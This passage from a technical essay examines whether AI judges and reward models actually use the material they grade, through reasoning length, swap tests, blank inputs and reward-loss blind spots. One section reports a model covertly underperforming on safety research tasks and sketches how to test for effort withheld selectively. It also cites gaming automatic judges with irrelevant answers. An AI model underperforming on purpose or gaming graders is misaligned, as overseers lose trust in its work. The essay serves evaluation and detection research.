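The two rows on hate speech come from the same decisions. Reasoning length accounts for only 2% to 4% of the variation in how long people took over a single decision. Davidson got the much higher figures by averaging nearly a thousand decisions for each of 28 combinations of terms, which removes most of the noise from slow readers, interruptions and the like. Reasoning length therefore seems to be a good guide to which kinds of case are hard, but a weak one for single verdicts, which is what an attention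 screen has to work on.

Some of the noise comes from the models. When Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times on each item, with the randomness its developer recommends, and averaged the reasoning lengths, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The estimate took 19 runs to stabilize, which is a lot of computation for checking one verdict. The difference between DeepSeek-R1 and a related model without built-in reasoning, prompted to think step by step, was also too small to be statistically reliable.

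Short reasoning wouldn't have to mean inattention even if length followed difficulty perfectly. In Davidson's experiment, people took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more. His explanation describes a form of satisficing. If only one post contains a slur, a rater can decide on that alone, but if both contain the same one, the rater has to look at the topic, the replies and the number of likes. Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentioned such details more often when the slurs were identical. So the shortest reasoning came from cases that one detail could reasonably settle, and its length doesn't show whether a judge checked the replies and found nothing important or ignored them.

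Another objection is that models may have learned from training examples how much to write about problems that look hard. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes, whose difficulty can be measured exactly. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of the steps that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, took to solve it. On new mazes of the same type, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its working visibly followed the number of steps A* needed. On mazes from a program with a different design, this relationship disappeared. The model failed on 95 of 100 grids with no walls, and it sometimes kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

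Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs. That may be right for their model, but the model can't cross an empty grid, so it isn't much of a guide to how a competent judge behaves. It also learned only by imitation, whereas Davidson points out that developers also train many current reasoning models with rewards for correct answers. He adds that his posts were new and similar in length. I still expect the maze result to matter for judges that receive unusual material, because that is where reasoning length is least trustworthy and where a developer would most want a check.

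### When long reasoning is the bad sign

A response-time screen flags quick answers because people who give up tend to do so early. Wang's results suggest that models often show the opposite pattern. Among people who attempted the same abstract puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. The fastest quarter of the failures had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter, so some people seem to have stopped early while others kept working without success.

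The models' failed attempts were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones. Harder puzzles account for some of this gap, but the difference between people and models remained when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. Failed attempts also contained more phrases like "wait" and "let me reconsider" than successful attempts of the same length. He suggests that people may stop when further work seems unlikely to help, while models continue.

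Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so this mostly compares models that solved a puzzle with models that didn't. It doesn't show that the same model does worse when it writes more. The pattern also did not fully repeat on a test of relational reasoning, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test, so it provides weak evidence in either direction. For a judge, though, a screen that discards only short reasoning could easily remove the easy cases and keep the ones where the judge got confused.

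### Measuring depth instead of length

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose looking inside the model instead of counting its words. The activations at each layer can be converted into a prediction of the next token. This prediction often settles in an early layer for a word like "and", but it may keep changing until the last few layers for the number after an equals sign.

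Chen and colleagues compare each layer's prediction with the final one. They count a token as *deep-thinking* if the two predictions first become close in the last 15% or so of the layers. In a model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. The *deep-thinking ratio* is the share of such tokens in a response:

$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[c_t \geq \lceil 0.85L \rceil\right]$$

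Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $c_t$ is the layer at which the prediction of token $t$ settles, $L$ is the number of layers, and the half-brackets mean rounding up.

On four sets of difficult maths and science questions, the deep-thinking ratio had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, while the number of tokens had one of −0.59. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages, so each correlation rests on only five points and makes the measure look more precise than it is. A simpler measure of the model's confidence had an average correlation of 0.61. On one set of maths problems, Qwen3-30B's deep-thinking ratio had a correlation of −0.66 with accuracy.

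The measure also requires access to the model's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide. Chen and colleagues tested it on solving problems, not grading. A judge's prediction could settle late because two habits unrelated to the case conflict, so the ratio would need its own validation against swaps.

### Ten tokens or eight thousand

Judges can be accurate with almost no visible reasoning. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small models on marking solutions to maths, science and general-reasoning questions, with the correct answer supplied. In one setting, the judge had to answer with a single word and could write at most ten tokens. In the other, it was told to reason step by step and could write up to 8,192. The comparison covers 13 models, because the other three always reason first and would have run out of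 tokens before giving a verdict in the short setting.

| Judge | Accuracy with 10 tokens | Accuracy with 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |

Across all the questions, six of the 13 judges did better with ten tokens than with the long budget, but the results depended heavily on the type of question. Eight judges were more accurate with short verdicts on maths, and eight were more accurate with long reasoning on general reasoning. On a test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% with ten tokens and 94.6% with the long budget.

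A one-word verdict can still depend entirely on the case. If the answer key has 42 and the student wrote 41, the judge has little to reason about. A rule that discarded verdicts with little reasoning would have discarded Phi-4's most accurate ones.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the short prompt also told judges to look only at the student's final answer. Laddha and colleagues scored the verdicts by whether that answer was correct, so reading the rest of the solution could only distract the judge. Reasoning seems more useful when there is no answer key. On conversations, the scores of Phi-4-Reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of two much larger models, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary Phi-4. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, reasoning also made judges much more likely to follow a supplied reference.

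Long reasoning can also make a judge easier to sway. An instruction to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 88.2% to 86.9% with ten tokens, and from 87.6% to 75.7% with 8,192 tokens. Laddha and colleagues suggest that each extra token is another point at which the instruction can influence the reasoning.

None of these six studies of reasoning length or depth validates a minimum length below which a developer should discard a judge's verdict. Laddha and colleagues tested only two budgets, so they couldn't have located a cutoff between them, and their results suggest that a single cutoff is unlikely to work for all kinds of question. Davidson suggests using length to send difficult cases to human reviewers, which is more plausible because it doesn't assume that short reasoning is careless.

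A developer could validate a cutoff for one judge and one task by running the judge many times on the same cases, some with planted faults, and checking whether the shorter runs miss more faults. Comparing runs on the same case keeps its difficulty fixed. The developer would then need to test the cutoff on new cases, and test it again after changing the prompt or the model.

### Can a model satisfice?

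We can say that a model satisfices like a bored respondent only if we accept that effort is a burden to the rater, that the rater can put in less of it, and that doing so leaves a detectable trace.

**Effort is costly to the rater.** People get tired and have other things to do. A judge on its ten-thousandth case isn't tired, and the developer pays for the computation. But training can attach a cost to effort. Davidson notes that the training of open-weight reasoning models typically includes steps to improve efficiency, and one way to do this is to penalize long outputs. Suppose a developer rewards a judge as follows:

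$$\text{reward} = \mathbf{1}[\text{verdict correct}] - \lambda \times \text{reasoning tokens}$$

If 90% of the answers in training are right, a judge that always says "right" and writes no reasoning earns an average reward of 0.90. A judge that reasons carefully for 1,000 tokens and reaches 95% accuracy earns 0.95 − 1,000λ, where λ is the penalty per token. Training will therefore favour the judge that doesn't read whenever λ is above 0.00005. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, always saying "right" earns only 0.50, and λ would have to be nine times as large to have the same effect.

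So a modest length penalty and an unbalanced training set could produce a judge that behaves much like a satisficer. The penalty would apply only during training, but the judge would continue to write little once deployed, so its brevity would be more like an acquired habit than a decision to save effort.

A human rater can save effort on a case, but an AI judge that writes no reasoning can't. The amount of computation it does before its verdict depends almost entirely on the length of the prompt, and is the same for a careful proof as for nonsense of equal length. The judge may use the case poorly, but that saves no computation. The same is true of a reward model that returns only a score. The tokens that settle early in the work of Chen and colleagues don't save computation either, because the remaining layers still run.

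A reasoning judge can save effort by stopping after 50 tokens instead of 5,000. The models in Davidson's experiment wrote less when they could choose based on one detail. This is sensible if that detail is decisive, but it is weak satisficing if the policy required the judge to consider everything.

Response speed can reveal when people are economising on effort, because there is a minimum time in which anyone could read the question. A model has no equivalent minimum, since it has processed the whole prompt before it writes anything. The length of its reasoning is not a reliable sign either, because short reasoning may mean that the case was easy, and a model judge can write a thousand tokens restating the grading instructions without examining the answer. If the judge writes no reasoning, a developer has to rely on planted items and on whether the verdict changes when the case does.

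I think "satisficing" is a misleading name for what a judge without reasoning does. Like a satisficing respondent, it can return acceptable verdicts without using the case, but it saves no effort by doing so. The term fits a reasoning judge better, especially one trained with a penalty on length. Even then, a developer would need to show that the judge wrote less because it skipped checks the case needed, and not because the case needed less checking.

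### Saving effort and withholding it

A model may also work below its ability for reasons other than saving effort. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. This is closer to faking than to carelessness, because the model has to detect what a task is about before it can treat it differently.

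A judge that withholds effort only on some cases could pass planted items on routine cases, write as much reasoning as usual, and still grade those other cases badly. To look for this, a developer could give the judge the same cases with different descriptions of what the verdicts are for, and compare its accuracy. A careless judge should miss about as many faults under every description, while a judge that withholds effort should miss more under some descriptions than others.

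## Removing or swapping the case

One way to test whether a judge used the case is to take the case away. If a judge gives a recording 4 out of 5, and gives the same score when the recording is missing, it didn't need to hear the recording to reach that score. This test is more direct than measuring the length of the judge's reasoning, which is at best an indirect sign that the judge used the case.

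Survey researchers could rarely run such a test, because a person who finds a blank in place of a question will notice and probably become suspicious of the rest of the questionnaire. People also remember questions, so they can't answer one afresh after a detail is changed. An AI judge that receives each case in a separate request has no memory of the earlier ones, so a developer can have it grade the same case with the recording, without it, and with a different recording.

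Grading without the recording is a *blank-input test*, and grading with a substitute recording is a *swap test*. Both measure case dependence, and developers can adapt both to reward models, for example by replacing the prompt.

### Picking a winner when there is nothing to compare

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish a "Judge Datasheet" for each judge, much as manufacturers publish the error characteristics of a measuring instrument. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces even in complete darkness. A judge has a similar fault if it picks a winner when there is nothing to compare.

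To measure this, Usami and colleagues gave judges pairs of empty answers, pairs that contained only spaces, and pairs of identical answers. The judges could declare a tie. *Dark current* is the share of requests on which they picked a winner anyway:

$$DC = \frac{\text{requests on which the judge picks a winner}}{\text{requests with nothing to compare}}$$

The next measurement needs answers whose quality differs by a known amount. Usami and colleagues built answers at increasing levels of quality for each of ten tasks, with five required elements per task. Each level keeps the elements of the level below and adds one. For example, if the task were to write an invitation, level 2 might give the date and the place, and level 3 might add the time. The higher-level answer is better by construction, and because answers to the same task were matched for length, a judge couldn't identify it by picking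 the longer one. The *detection threshold* is the smallest difference, in elements, at which a judge picks the better answer at least 75% of the time.

Finally, the judges compared 60 pairs of answers that contained the same elements in different words. Neither answer is better, so any choice of a winner is a false preference. Each pair appeared in both orders, which gives four possible outcomes:

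- **Stable:** the same answer wins in both orders, so the judge is responding to its wording or style.
- **Positional:** the same position wins in both orders.
- **One-sided:** the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other.
- **No preference:** the judge declares a tie both times.

If $S$, $P$ and $O$ are the shares of stable, positional and one-sided pairs, the share of requests with a false preference is

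$$F = S + P + \tfrac{1}{2}O$$

The formula includes a factor of one half because a one-sided pair has a winner in only one of its two requests. It also gives the one-sided shares in the table, which covers three models from 2024.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark current | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| False preferences between equal answers | 100% | 99.2% | 25.8% |
| Stable pairs | 3.3% | 45.0% | 0% |
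| Positional pairs | 96.7% | 53.3% | 8.3% |
| One-sided pairs | 0% | 1.7% | 35.0% |
| Better answer chosen, one element apart | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Better answer chosen, five elements apart | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detection threshold, in elements | 4 | 1 or less | 1 or less |

Llama and the 14B Qwen model look almost the same in the second row, but for different reasons. Llama nearly always chose by position when the answers were equal. Usami and colleagues describe the 14B model as a mixture of stable and positional preferences. They may be right, but a judge that never declared a tie and chose at random on each request would also produce about 50% of each. Repeating the requests would help distinguish these explanations. The difference matters when comparing two chatbots, because a stable preference for one style of wording favours the same chatbot every time, while random choices only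 add noise.

A stable preference is a fault here because the task defined quality by the list of elements. It may not be a fault in other tasks, since some graders are supposed to reward good style.

### Why a stricter rule about ties doesn't sharpen the judge

The 32B model did best of the three, but it still picked a winner in about a quarter of the requests with equal answers. Usami and colleagues tried to fix this by telling it more firmly to declare a tie whenever the answers differed only in wording, style, fluency or length.

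| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| False preferences between equal answers | 25.8% | 0% |
| Better answer chosen, one element apart | 94% | 50% |
| Tie declared, one element apart | 6% | 50% |
| Worse answer chosen, one element apart | 0% | 0% |
| Better answer chosen, five elements apart | 100% | 100% |

The false preferences disappeared, but so did almost half of the correct choices between answers that differed by one element. A missing element isn't a matter of style, so a judge that applied the strict instruction exactly would still have found it.

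The strict instruction raised the judge's *threshold*, the amount of evidence it needed to pick a winner, but did not improve its *resolution*, the ability to tell a small difference from none. Turning down a smoke alarm's sensitivity has the same effect. The alarm stops going off for burnt toast but also misses small fires, because it is no better at telling the two apart.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate these two things, measures resolution with a quantity called *d′* ("d-prime"):

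$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With the ordinary instruction, a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 25.8% give a d′ of about 2.2. If d′ stayed at 2.2 while the hit rate fell to 50%, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.4%, or fewer than two of the 120 requests with equal answers. The judge had no false alarms, which is compatible with unchanged resolution, but two instructions can't rule out a modest change.

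How strict the instruction should be depends on whether false preferences or false ties do more harm. Someone ranking many chatbots from thousands of comparisons can tolerate some false preferences, but someone claiming that one particular answer is better should prefer a judge that declares too many ties.

### Five judges of generated music

Ladders like this one are artificial. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports related tests on real output. The tests used 2,748 music clips that 31 systems had generated from written prompts like those a user might type. Fourteen music experts had rated the clips for musical quality and fit to the prompt. Five openly available models that accept both sound and text also rated the clips, on a scale from 1 to 5.

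The obvious first test is to remove the audio and see whether the judge's ratings still correlate with the experts'. It is hard to know what correlation to expect, because some prompts are easier than others. If every system produces a decent solo piano piece and a bad opera, a judge could predict part of the experts' ratings from the words "solo piano". Using the prompt this way doesn't mean the test is flawed.

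Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore measured how well the prompt alone predicts the experts' ratings. For each clip, they estimated the prompt's effect from the experts' ratings of other systems' clips for the same prompt. This estimate had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the experts' quality ratings and 0.19 with their fit ratings. Without audio, the five judges' quality ratings had correlations of 0.01 to 0.05 with the experts' ratings, which is not reliably different from 0.08. Their fit ratings had correlations of 0.02 to 0.07, which is clearly below 0.19, so the judges predicted fit less well from the prompt than the estimate did.

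Within the output of a single music system, the same prompt-only control reaches a correlation of 0.28 with the experts' ratings of fit. The four smaller judges reached only 0.17 to 0.23 with the audio playing. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since the control is built from expert ratings that no judge had. But it shows that a correlation of 0.2 alone isn't enough to tell whether a judge listened.

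The swap test can tell. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced each clip with another system's clip for the same prompt, of about the same length, and fitted the judge's scores to the expert ratings of both clips:

$$s = b_1 e_{\text{played}} + b_2 e_{\text{replaced}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score and the $e$'s are the expert ratings, all in standard deviations, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. If the judge listens, $b_1$ should be clearly larger than $b_2$. For a judge that relies on the prompt, the two coefficients should be about equal, because both clips share the same prompt.

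| Judge | Quality: correlation with audio | Quality: clip played | Quality: clip replaced | Fit to prompt: clip played | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 69% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 78% |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 25% |

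When rating fit, all five judges followed the clip that was playing, and the replaced clip had no positive effect on any of them. Only Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni reliably followed the playing clip when rating quality.

When instructed to rate a clip's quality, even Qwen3-Omni, whose verdicts depended on the recording, seems to have largely rated how well the clip matched its prompt. The model's quality scores tracked the experts' ratings of fit (a coefficient of 0.37) much more than their ratings of quality (0.07). When the same clip appeared under the wrong prompt, its quality score fell by an average of 1.05 points out of 5.

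The last column comes from an order swap, in which the judges chose the better of two clips for the same prompt, once in each order. Music Flamingo chose the second clip both times in 99% of the 600 pairs. For the four smaller judges, the rate hardly changed with the difference in quality between the clips. For Qwen3-Omni, it fell from 30% when the experts rated the clips nearly alike to 19% when they rated them far apart, as one would expect from a judge that uses the audio but relies on position when the clips are similar in quality.

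The clips still affected Music Flamingo's probabilities, but too weakly to change its verdicts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged those probabilities over the two orders, which cancels position bias, the resulting choice agreed with the experts on 66% of pairs, almost the same as Qwen3-Omni's 67%.

None of these results can be assumed to hold in a new set-up. Across three wordings of the same instruction, Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts on quality ranged from 0.00 to 0.25, and Qwen3-Omni's from 0.13 to 0.31. For four of the five judges, changing the wording mattered about as much as changing the judge. On a second collection of songs, Qwen3-Omni chose the same position in both orders for 54% of pairs, more than twice its rate on the first. Developers should test a judge with the exact instruction and the kind of material it will be used with.

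### Judges that grade answers about pictures

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how explanations sway judges, using blank images as a control. The judges decided whether an answer to a question about a picture, such as a chart or a medical scan, was correct. In some conditions, the answer came with an explanation supporting it, whether or not the answer was correct.

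Eleven judges graded the answers with the real image and with a blank one. Cai and colleagues measured each judge's *rejection-rate gap*, which is the share of wrong answers it rejected minus the share of right answers it rejected. This is the same as the difference D for the imaginary judges A, B and C. A judge that ignores the case has a gap of 0.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Gap, in points |
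|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, real image | 42.6% | 25.9% | 16.7 |
| No explanation, blank image | 59.9% | 54.3% | 5.6 |
| Plain explanation, real image | 25.7% | 12.8% | 12.9 |
| Plain explanation, blank image | 37.1% | 29.6% | 7.5 |

They also calculated d′, counting an accepted right answer as a hit and an accepted wrong answer as a false alarm. d′ is useful because the gap shrinks when a judge rejects almost everything or almost nothing. A judge that rejects 50% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a gap of 34 points and a d′ of about 1. If it became much more lenient, rejecting 2.3% of wrong answers and 0.13% of right ones, the gap would fall to about 2 points but d′ would still be about 1.

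Across the 11 judges and four explanation conditions, d′ was lower with the blank image in 40 of the 44 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash showed a clear drop. Without explanations, it rejected 40.6% of wrong answers and 6.1% of right ones when it had the real image (d′ of about 1.3), and 52.1% and 47.6% when it had a blank one (d′ of about 0.1). So the judges did use the pictures, though most used them badly. The questions were hard, and even with the real image the average judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

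Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested more ways of removing and swapping parts of the case. Their benchmark has 1,804 examples, and 26 judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. A judge should lower its score when an essential part of the case is missing or doesn't belong, and the measure of this, *bias-deviation*, is the average of

$$\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}$$

where $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ is the score after the change. Cases that scored 1 to begin with are left out, since they have no room to fall. A drop from 9 to 5 gives 0.5, a drop to the minimum gives 1, and an unchanged score gives 0. A second measure, *bias-conformity*, checks that scores stay put after changes that shouldn't matter, such as mild edits to the image:

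$$1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y - 1,\, 10 - y)}$$

The test with harmless changes is needed because a judge whose scores vary erratically would otherwise look sensitive. Most judges did well on it, with averages between 0.84 and 0.91 for the four kinds of harmless change.

The next table gives bias-deviation for four of the judges, all in reasoning mode except Qwen, and the average over every model and mode tested.

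| Judge | Image blacked out | Question deleted | Both removed | Unrelated question | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Nearly every judge marked down an answer to the wrong question. A judge can pass that test without looking at the image, because the text alone reveals the mismatch. Swapping in an unrelated image is a better test of whether a judge looks, and the judges differed enormously on it. When both the question and the image were removed, leaving just the answer, the scores GPT-5.1 gave fell on average by only about a fifth of the available points. Weak general ability doesn't explain its results, since it was one of the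 strongest models of late 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of these judges, so a developer would need to rerun the test on a current one.

### Are blank inputs a special case?

Judges rarely see anything like a black rectangle or an empty answer in normal use, so their response to one may be a poor guide to how they treat ordinary cases. There is good evidence that some judges handle blanks differently. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B rejected 44% of wrong answers and 27% of right ones with the real image, but 87% and 85% with a blank one. It seems to have treated the missing image as a reason to reject. Gemma 3-27B rejected fewer answers of both kinds with the blank image.

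This matters most for blank-input tests that measure only how often the judge approves. Qwen3-VL-32B's change in approval would suggest that it depends strongly on the image, when much of the change could come from a tendency to reject anything with a blank attached. The gap and d′ are less affected, because rejecting right and wrong answers alike doesn't help the judge tell them apart.

The Judge Datasheet shows that dark current, which measures what a judge does with blanks, can mislead in both directions. The 14B Qwen model had no dark current, yet it picked a winner in 99% of requests with equally good answers. Llama had a dark current of 67%, yet it chose the better answer every time when the two were five elements apart. A judge that behaves badly when it has nothing to go on may therefore still read a case that contains clear evidence.

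Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got similar results from three ways of removing the audio: leaving it out, playing 30 seconds of silence, and telling the judge that no audio was available. The correlations with expert ratings of quality were between 0.00 and 0.05 under all three. Lee, Park and Im let three judges answer "N/A" when the evidence was insufficient, and the judges did so in 7% to 26% of cases. When they did grade an answer with the image or question missing, they marked it down even less than they had without the "N/A" option. For GPT-5 mini, the average bias-deviation on these tests fell from 0.22 to 0.15. The low scores on the benchmark were therefore not just a result of forcing judges to grade answers without enough evidence.

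Meaningless input can also turn up in practice if someone has a reason to submit it. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that giving the same irrelevant answer to every question could win top scores from automatic judges.

Swaps mostly avoid the problem because the substitute is an ordinary case. For example, a second clip for the same prompt looks no stranger to the judge than the first. But the substitute must be close to the original, since an answer about dinosaurs attached to a question about tax is almost as conspicuous as a blank.

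### What the rest of the case gives away

A judge may have good reasons to reach the same verdict when part of the case is missing. If an answer about a photograph contradicts itself, a judge can mark it down without seeing the photograph. If the question is deleted, a judge can often guess it from the answer and the image, which may be why even Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores so little in that test.

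*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in judges that choose between two answers about an image. Its *image reliance score* is a judge's agreement with human preferences when it has the image, minus its agreement without the image. Across six judges and two benchmarks, the score never exceeded about 4 points. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it.

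Zou and colleagues conclude that the judges make almost no use of the images, but part of the explanation is that judges had little to gain from using them on the first benchmark. Without showing GPT-4o the image, they had it pick out the more informative answer in each pair, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context. People had preferred that answer in 68% of the first benchmark's pairs. Always choosing it would therefore give 68% agreement, slightly more than any of the six judges achieved with the image.

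In the remaining 32% of pairs, people preferred the less informative answer, usually because the more informative one got something wrong about the image. These pairs are a much better test of whether judges use the image. The judge models that Zou and colleagues highlight were 41 to 59 points less accurate on them. The image also made more difference on these pairs, so the judges weren't ignoring it completely. When Zou and colleagues rebalanced the benchmark so that the more informative answer won only half the time, overall accuracy fell from above 65% to around 55%.

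A small drop after removing the image can thus mean that the judge ignored it or that the text was enough. To tell which, a developer needs to know how well anyone could do from the text alone, just as interpreting the music study required knowing how much could be predicted from the prompt. A simple rule or a model trained only on the remaining text can give a rough estimate. Better still, the developer can choose cases where the text doesn't help, for example by pairing each answer with two pictures, one that makes it right and one that makes it wrong.

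### From a gap to a single verdict

All of these results describe groups of verdicts, but a developer may want to know whether the judge read a particular case. A difference in accuracy is especially unhelpful for this because changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o's agreement with people fell by one point without the image, which could mean that 1% of its verdicts changed, or that 68% did and almost as many became right as became wrong. Changes cancelled out in a similar way when Omar and colleagues added pictures to sentences. Studies should therefore report the share of verdicts that changed, alongside the baseline from repeated requests.

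Testing the individual case helps, but how much depends on why the judge skips cases. The imaginary Judge C reads 30% of cases, with 92% accuracy, and passes the rest unread. Suppose that a feature of the case, such as its length, determines whether C reads it, so that C reads both versions of a case or neither. Swapping a right answer for a wrong one then distinguishes the cases C read from those it skipped very well. If the verdict changes, C must have read the case, and if it stays the same, the chance that C read it is only about 6%.

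Suppose instead that C decides at random, on each request, whether to read the case. A changed verdict then shows that C probably read the substitute, but it raises the developer's estimate of the chance that C read the original only from 30% to about 33%.

Running C repeatedly on answers known to be wrong can show whether it skips cases at random or always skips the same ones. If it skips at random, it will reject any given wrong answer in about 28% of runs. If it always skips the same cases, it will pass most wrong answers in every run and reject the rest in nearly every run.

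## Reward models that score an answer without its question

A developer has far fewer ways to test a reward model than a prompted judge. A reward model returns only a number, so it can't carry out a planted instruction like "select option 5", and it gives no reasons to compare with the verdict. It scores each response separately, so the developer can't check whether swapping the order of the responses changes the result. It also makes a single pass over the text, so its speed can't be used to measure effort.

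A developer can still test a reward model by changing the input and watching the score, as in the blank-input tests of prompted judges. Because the score is a fine-grained number, the developer can see small shifts that a pass-or-fail verdict would hide. Developers can also still plant pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and benchmarks such as RewardBench consist of such pairs. But a reward model can do well on them without using the prompt.

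### What the training loss leaves open

The usual training objective for a reward model, the *Bradley–Terry loss*, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the response people chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $r$ is the score. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The prompt appears in both terms, but the formula doesn't force the model to use it.

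Suppose people chose the longer response in 80% of the training pairs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* gives the usual explanation for such a pattern, which is that people tend to prefer more detailed responses, and these take more words. A reward model that scores both responses equally has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If it always scores the longer response ln 4 (about 1.39) points higher, its loss falls to 0.50 and it picks the chosen response 80% of the time, regardless of the prompts.

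More data of the same kind won't necessarily correct this. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that there are far more possible responses than training examples, so the same two responses rarely appear under two different prompts. The model can therefore keep widening the gap between the two scores in each pair by learning about the responses alone. The dataset would penalise this only if it also included the same pair under a prompt that reverses the preference.

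The loss also has a blind spot for the prompt. Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends only on the prompt, and add it to every score:

$$[r(x, y_c) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

A reward model could add three points to every answer to a cooking question without changing its loss, its accuracy on pairs or its choice of the best answer to each question, because the offset cancels when answers to the same question are compared. The offset matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping the top 30% of a large dataset for training. Cooking answers would then displace better answers to other questions.

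In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show that a reward model can rank pairs more accurately than another but be worse at selecting responses across prompts. They trained small reward models on responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version had to match each prompt's average rating and another did not. The version without that target ranked pairs slightly better, at 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each version kept its top 30% of responses across all prompts, the responses kept by the version without the target were rated 0.118 points lower on average.

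A test can get around both blind spots by using two prompts and two responses. Take a long and a short explanation of photosynthesis, and ask for an explanation "in detail" ($x_1$) or "in one sentence" ($x_2$). With $y_1$ as the long response and $y_2$ as the short one, compute

$$M = [r(x_1, y_1) - r(x_1, y_2)] - [r(x_2, y_1) - r(x_2, y_2)]$$

Any offset for the prompt cancels within each bracket, and any fixed bonus for a response cancels between the brackets. A model that adds a score for the prompt to a separate score for the response therefore gets $M = 0$. If the long response scores 3 points higher than the short one under the first prompt and 1 point higher under the second, $M$ is 2. That model uses the prompt, but not enough, because it still scores the long response higher when the second prompt asks for one sentence. The developer should therefore check the sign of each bracket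 as well as $M$.

### Deleting the question from maths problems

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, February 2025) tested reward models that score solutions to maths problems. This early study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. They had learned from solutions marked correct or incorrect, so the Bradley–Terry argument doesn't apply to them directly, though they could still have learned shortcuts from the solutions alone.

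Xu and colleagues measured how much reward model scores changed when they removed parts of the input. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing half of the solution steps changed them more, especially when it was the second half, and keeping only the final answer changed them most. In a separate comparison, pairing a solution with a different question changed the scores moderately, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them more.

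They also used the scores to pick one of several solutions to each problem. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four sets of problems. The strong solver was a 7-billion-parameter maths model that made 16 attempts per problem, and the weak solver was a 1-billion-parameter general model that made eight. The two solvers had different reward models.

| What the reward model received | Strong solver | Weak solver |
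|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one attempt, no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the steps | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the steps | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| A different question and the full solution | 65.4% | 24.0% |

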